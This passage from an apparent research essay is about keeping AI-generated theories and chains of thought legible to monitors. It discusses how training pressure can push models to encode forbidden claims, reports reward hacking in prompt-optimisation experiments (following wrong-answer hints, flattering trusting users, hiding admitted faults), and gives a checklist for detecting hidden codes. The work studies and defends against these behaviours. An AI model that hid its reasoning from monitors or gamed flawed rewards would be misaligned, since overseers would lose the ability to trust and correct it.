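The last change, which needs no extra computation, is to let a monitor read the theories without letting its objections affect training. Otherwise, a penalty on a forbidden claim can favour a coded version of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly argues that the written reasoning of reasoning models is worth monitoring because it may contain things, such as an intent to misbehave, that training rewards the models for leaving out of their final output.

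This rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its reinforcement learning runs had graded the models' chains of thought, although its policy was to avoid this. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster ones, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but said it couldn't rule out effects harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less useful to monitors, and it kept the policy. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis.

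A company's assurance that its graders don't see the reasoning therefore needs checking against the training records. Keeping the grading separate from the text is even harder for a theory generator, because the scorer has to read the theory. The developers need to confirm that the score measures only how well the theory predicts the records, with no added term for tone or content.

The drawback is that the generator will keep writing theories that people object to. If a theory blames the night crew, the monitor can flag it, and a manager can withhold it or investigate. Someone has to do this for every flagged theory, and as flags increase, people will be more tempted to train the generator not to write such theories.

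### Letting a language model edit the theories

Developers could also keep the writer's weights fixed. An ordinary language model would propose a theory, receive a score for it and revise it, as in the WorldLLM search. The writer would then never get the many small weight updates that could train it to use a private code.

The best evidence that such text stays legible comes from prompt optimisation, which improves a model's instructions instead of its weights. Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises another model's instructions to raise a reward. They applied it to three tasks with flawed rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In the second, the reward favoured agreeing with mistaken users if they were trusting, but not if they were sceptical.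 In the third, a model had to build chains of linked words and criticise its own work, and a grader marked it down for admitting faults.

The optimised instructions that often led a model to exploit the flaw usually described the trick in plain English. Another language model could then delete the offending instructions, which generally reduced the exploitation and improved performance on the real task. When models trained by reinforcement learning exploited the flaw at similar rates, they mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning.

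Plain text again performed worse on two of the three tasks, where no set of instructions achieved as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing GEPA some examples from a model already trained on the task narrowed the gap. For the pumps, this suggests that an edited theory might predict less well than one from a trained generator.

The instructions also weren't completely transparent. In a few cases, the deletions removed the main description of a trick but left other phrases that indirectly encouraged it. When a model already tended to exploit a flaw, the instructions didn't need to mention it. Likewise, a theory wouldn't need to explain "mossy" to a scorer that already associates the word with the north side. Legibility also depends on how the prompt is edited, since methods that search for effective prompts by following gradients can produce strings that look random. Biddulph and Carroll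 expect prompts to stay legible unless somebody trains the editing model to write illegibly. Their experiments used instructions and didn't test theories about data.

### A checklist for the pump generator

1. Find out what computes the likelihood. If it is a program, read its constants and special cases. If it is a language model, find out whether it ever trained on the generator's theories.
2. Check that the prior has not seen the pump records and has full weight against the likelihood.
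3. Look for penalties on content, such as theories that blame the night crew. Include the filters, the prior's earlier training and the rule for choosing between saved versions.
4. Rewrite a sample of theories several times each, together with engineers' theories of similar length and detail. If the generator's lose 15 bits more, restore the dropped claims and try new pumps before concluding that there is a code.
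5. Compare the probabilities of "pumps fail more often in humid rooms" and "in humid rooms, pumps fail more often" for many factories. The ratio should stay the same.
6. Give engineers and the scorer the same theories, and see how much each improves at predicting failures in new pumps and at naming the worst wing.
7. Ask the scorer whether a dry room on the north side is humid, with the factory's theories in the prompt.
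8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 as training continues, since a code can appear late.
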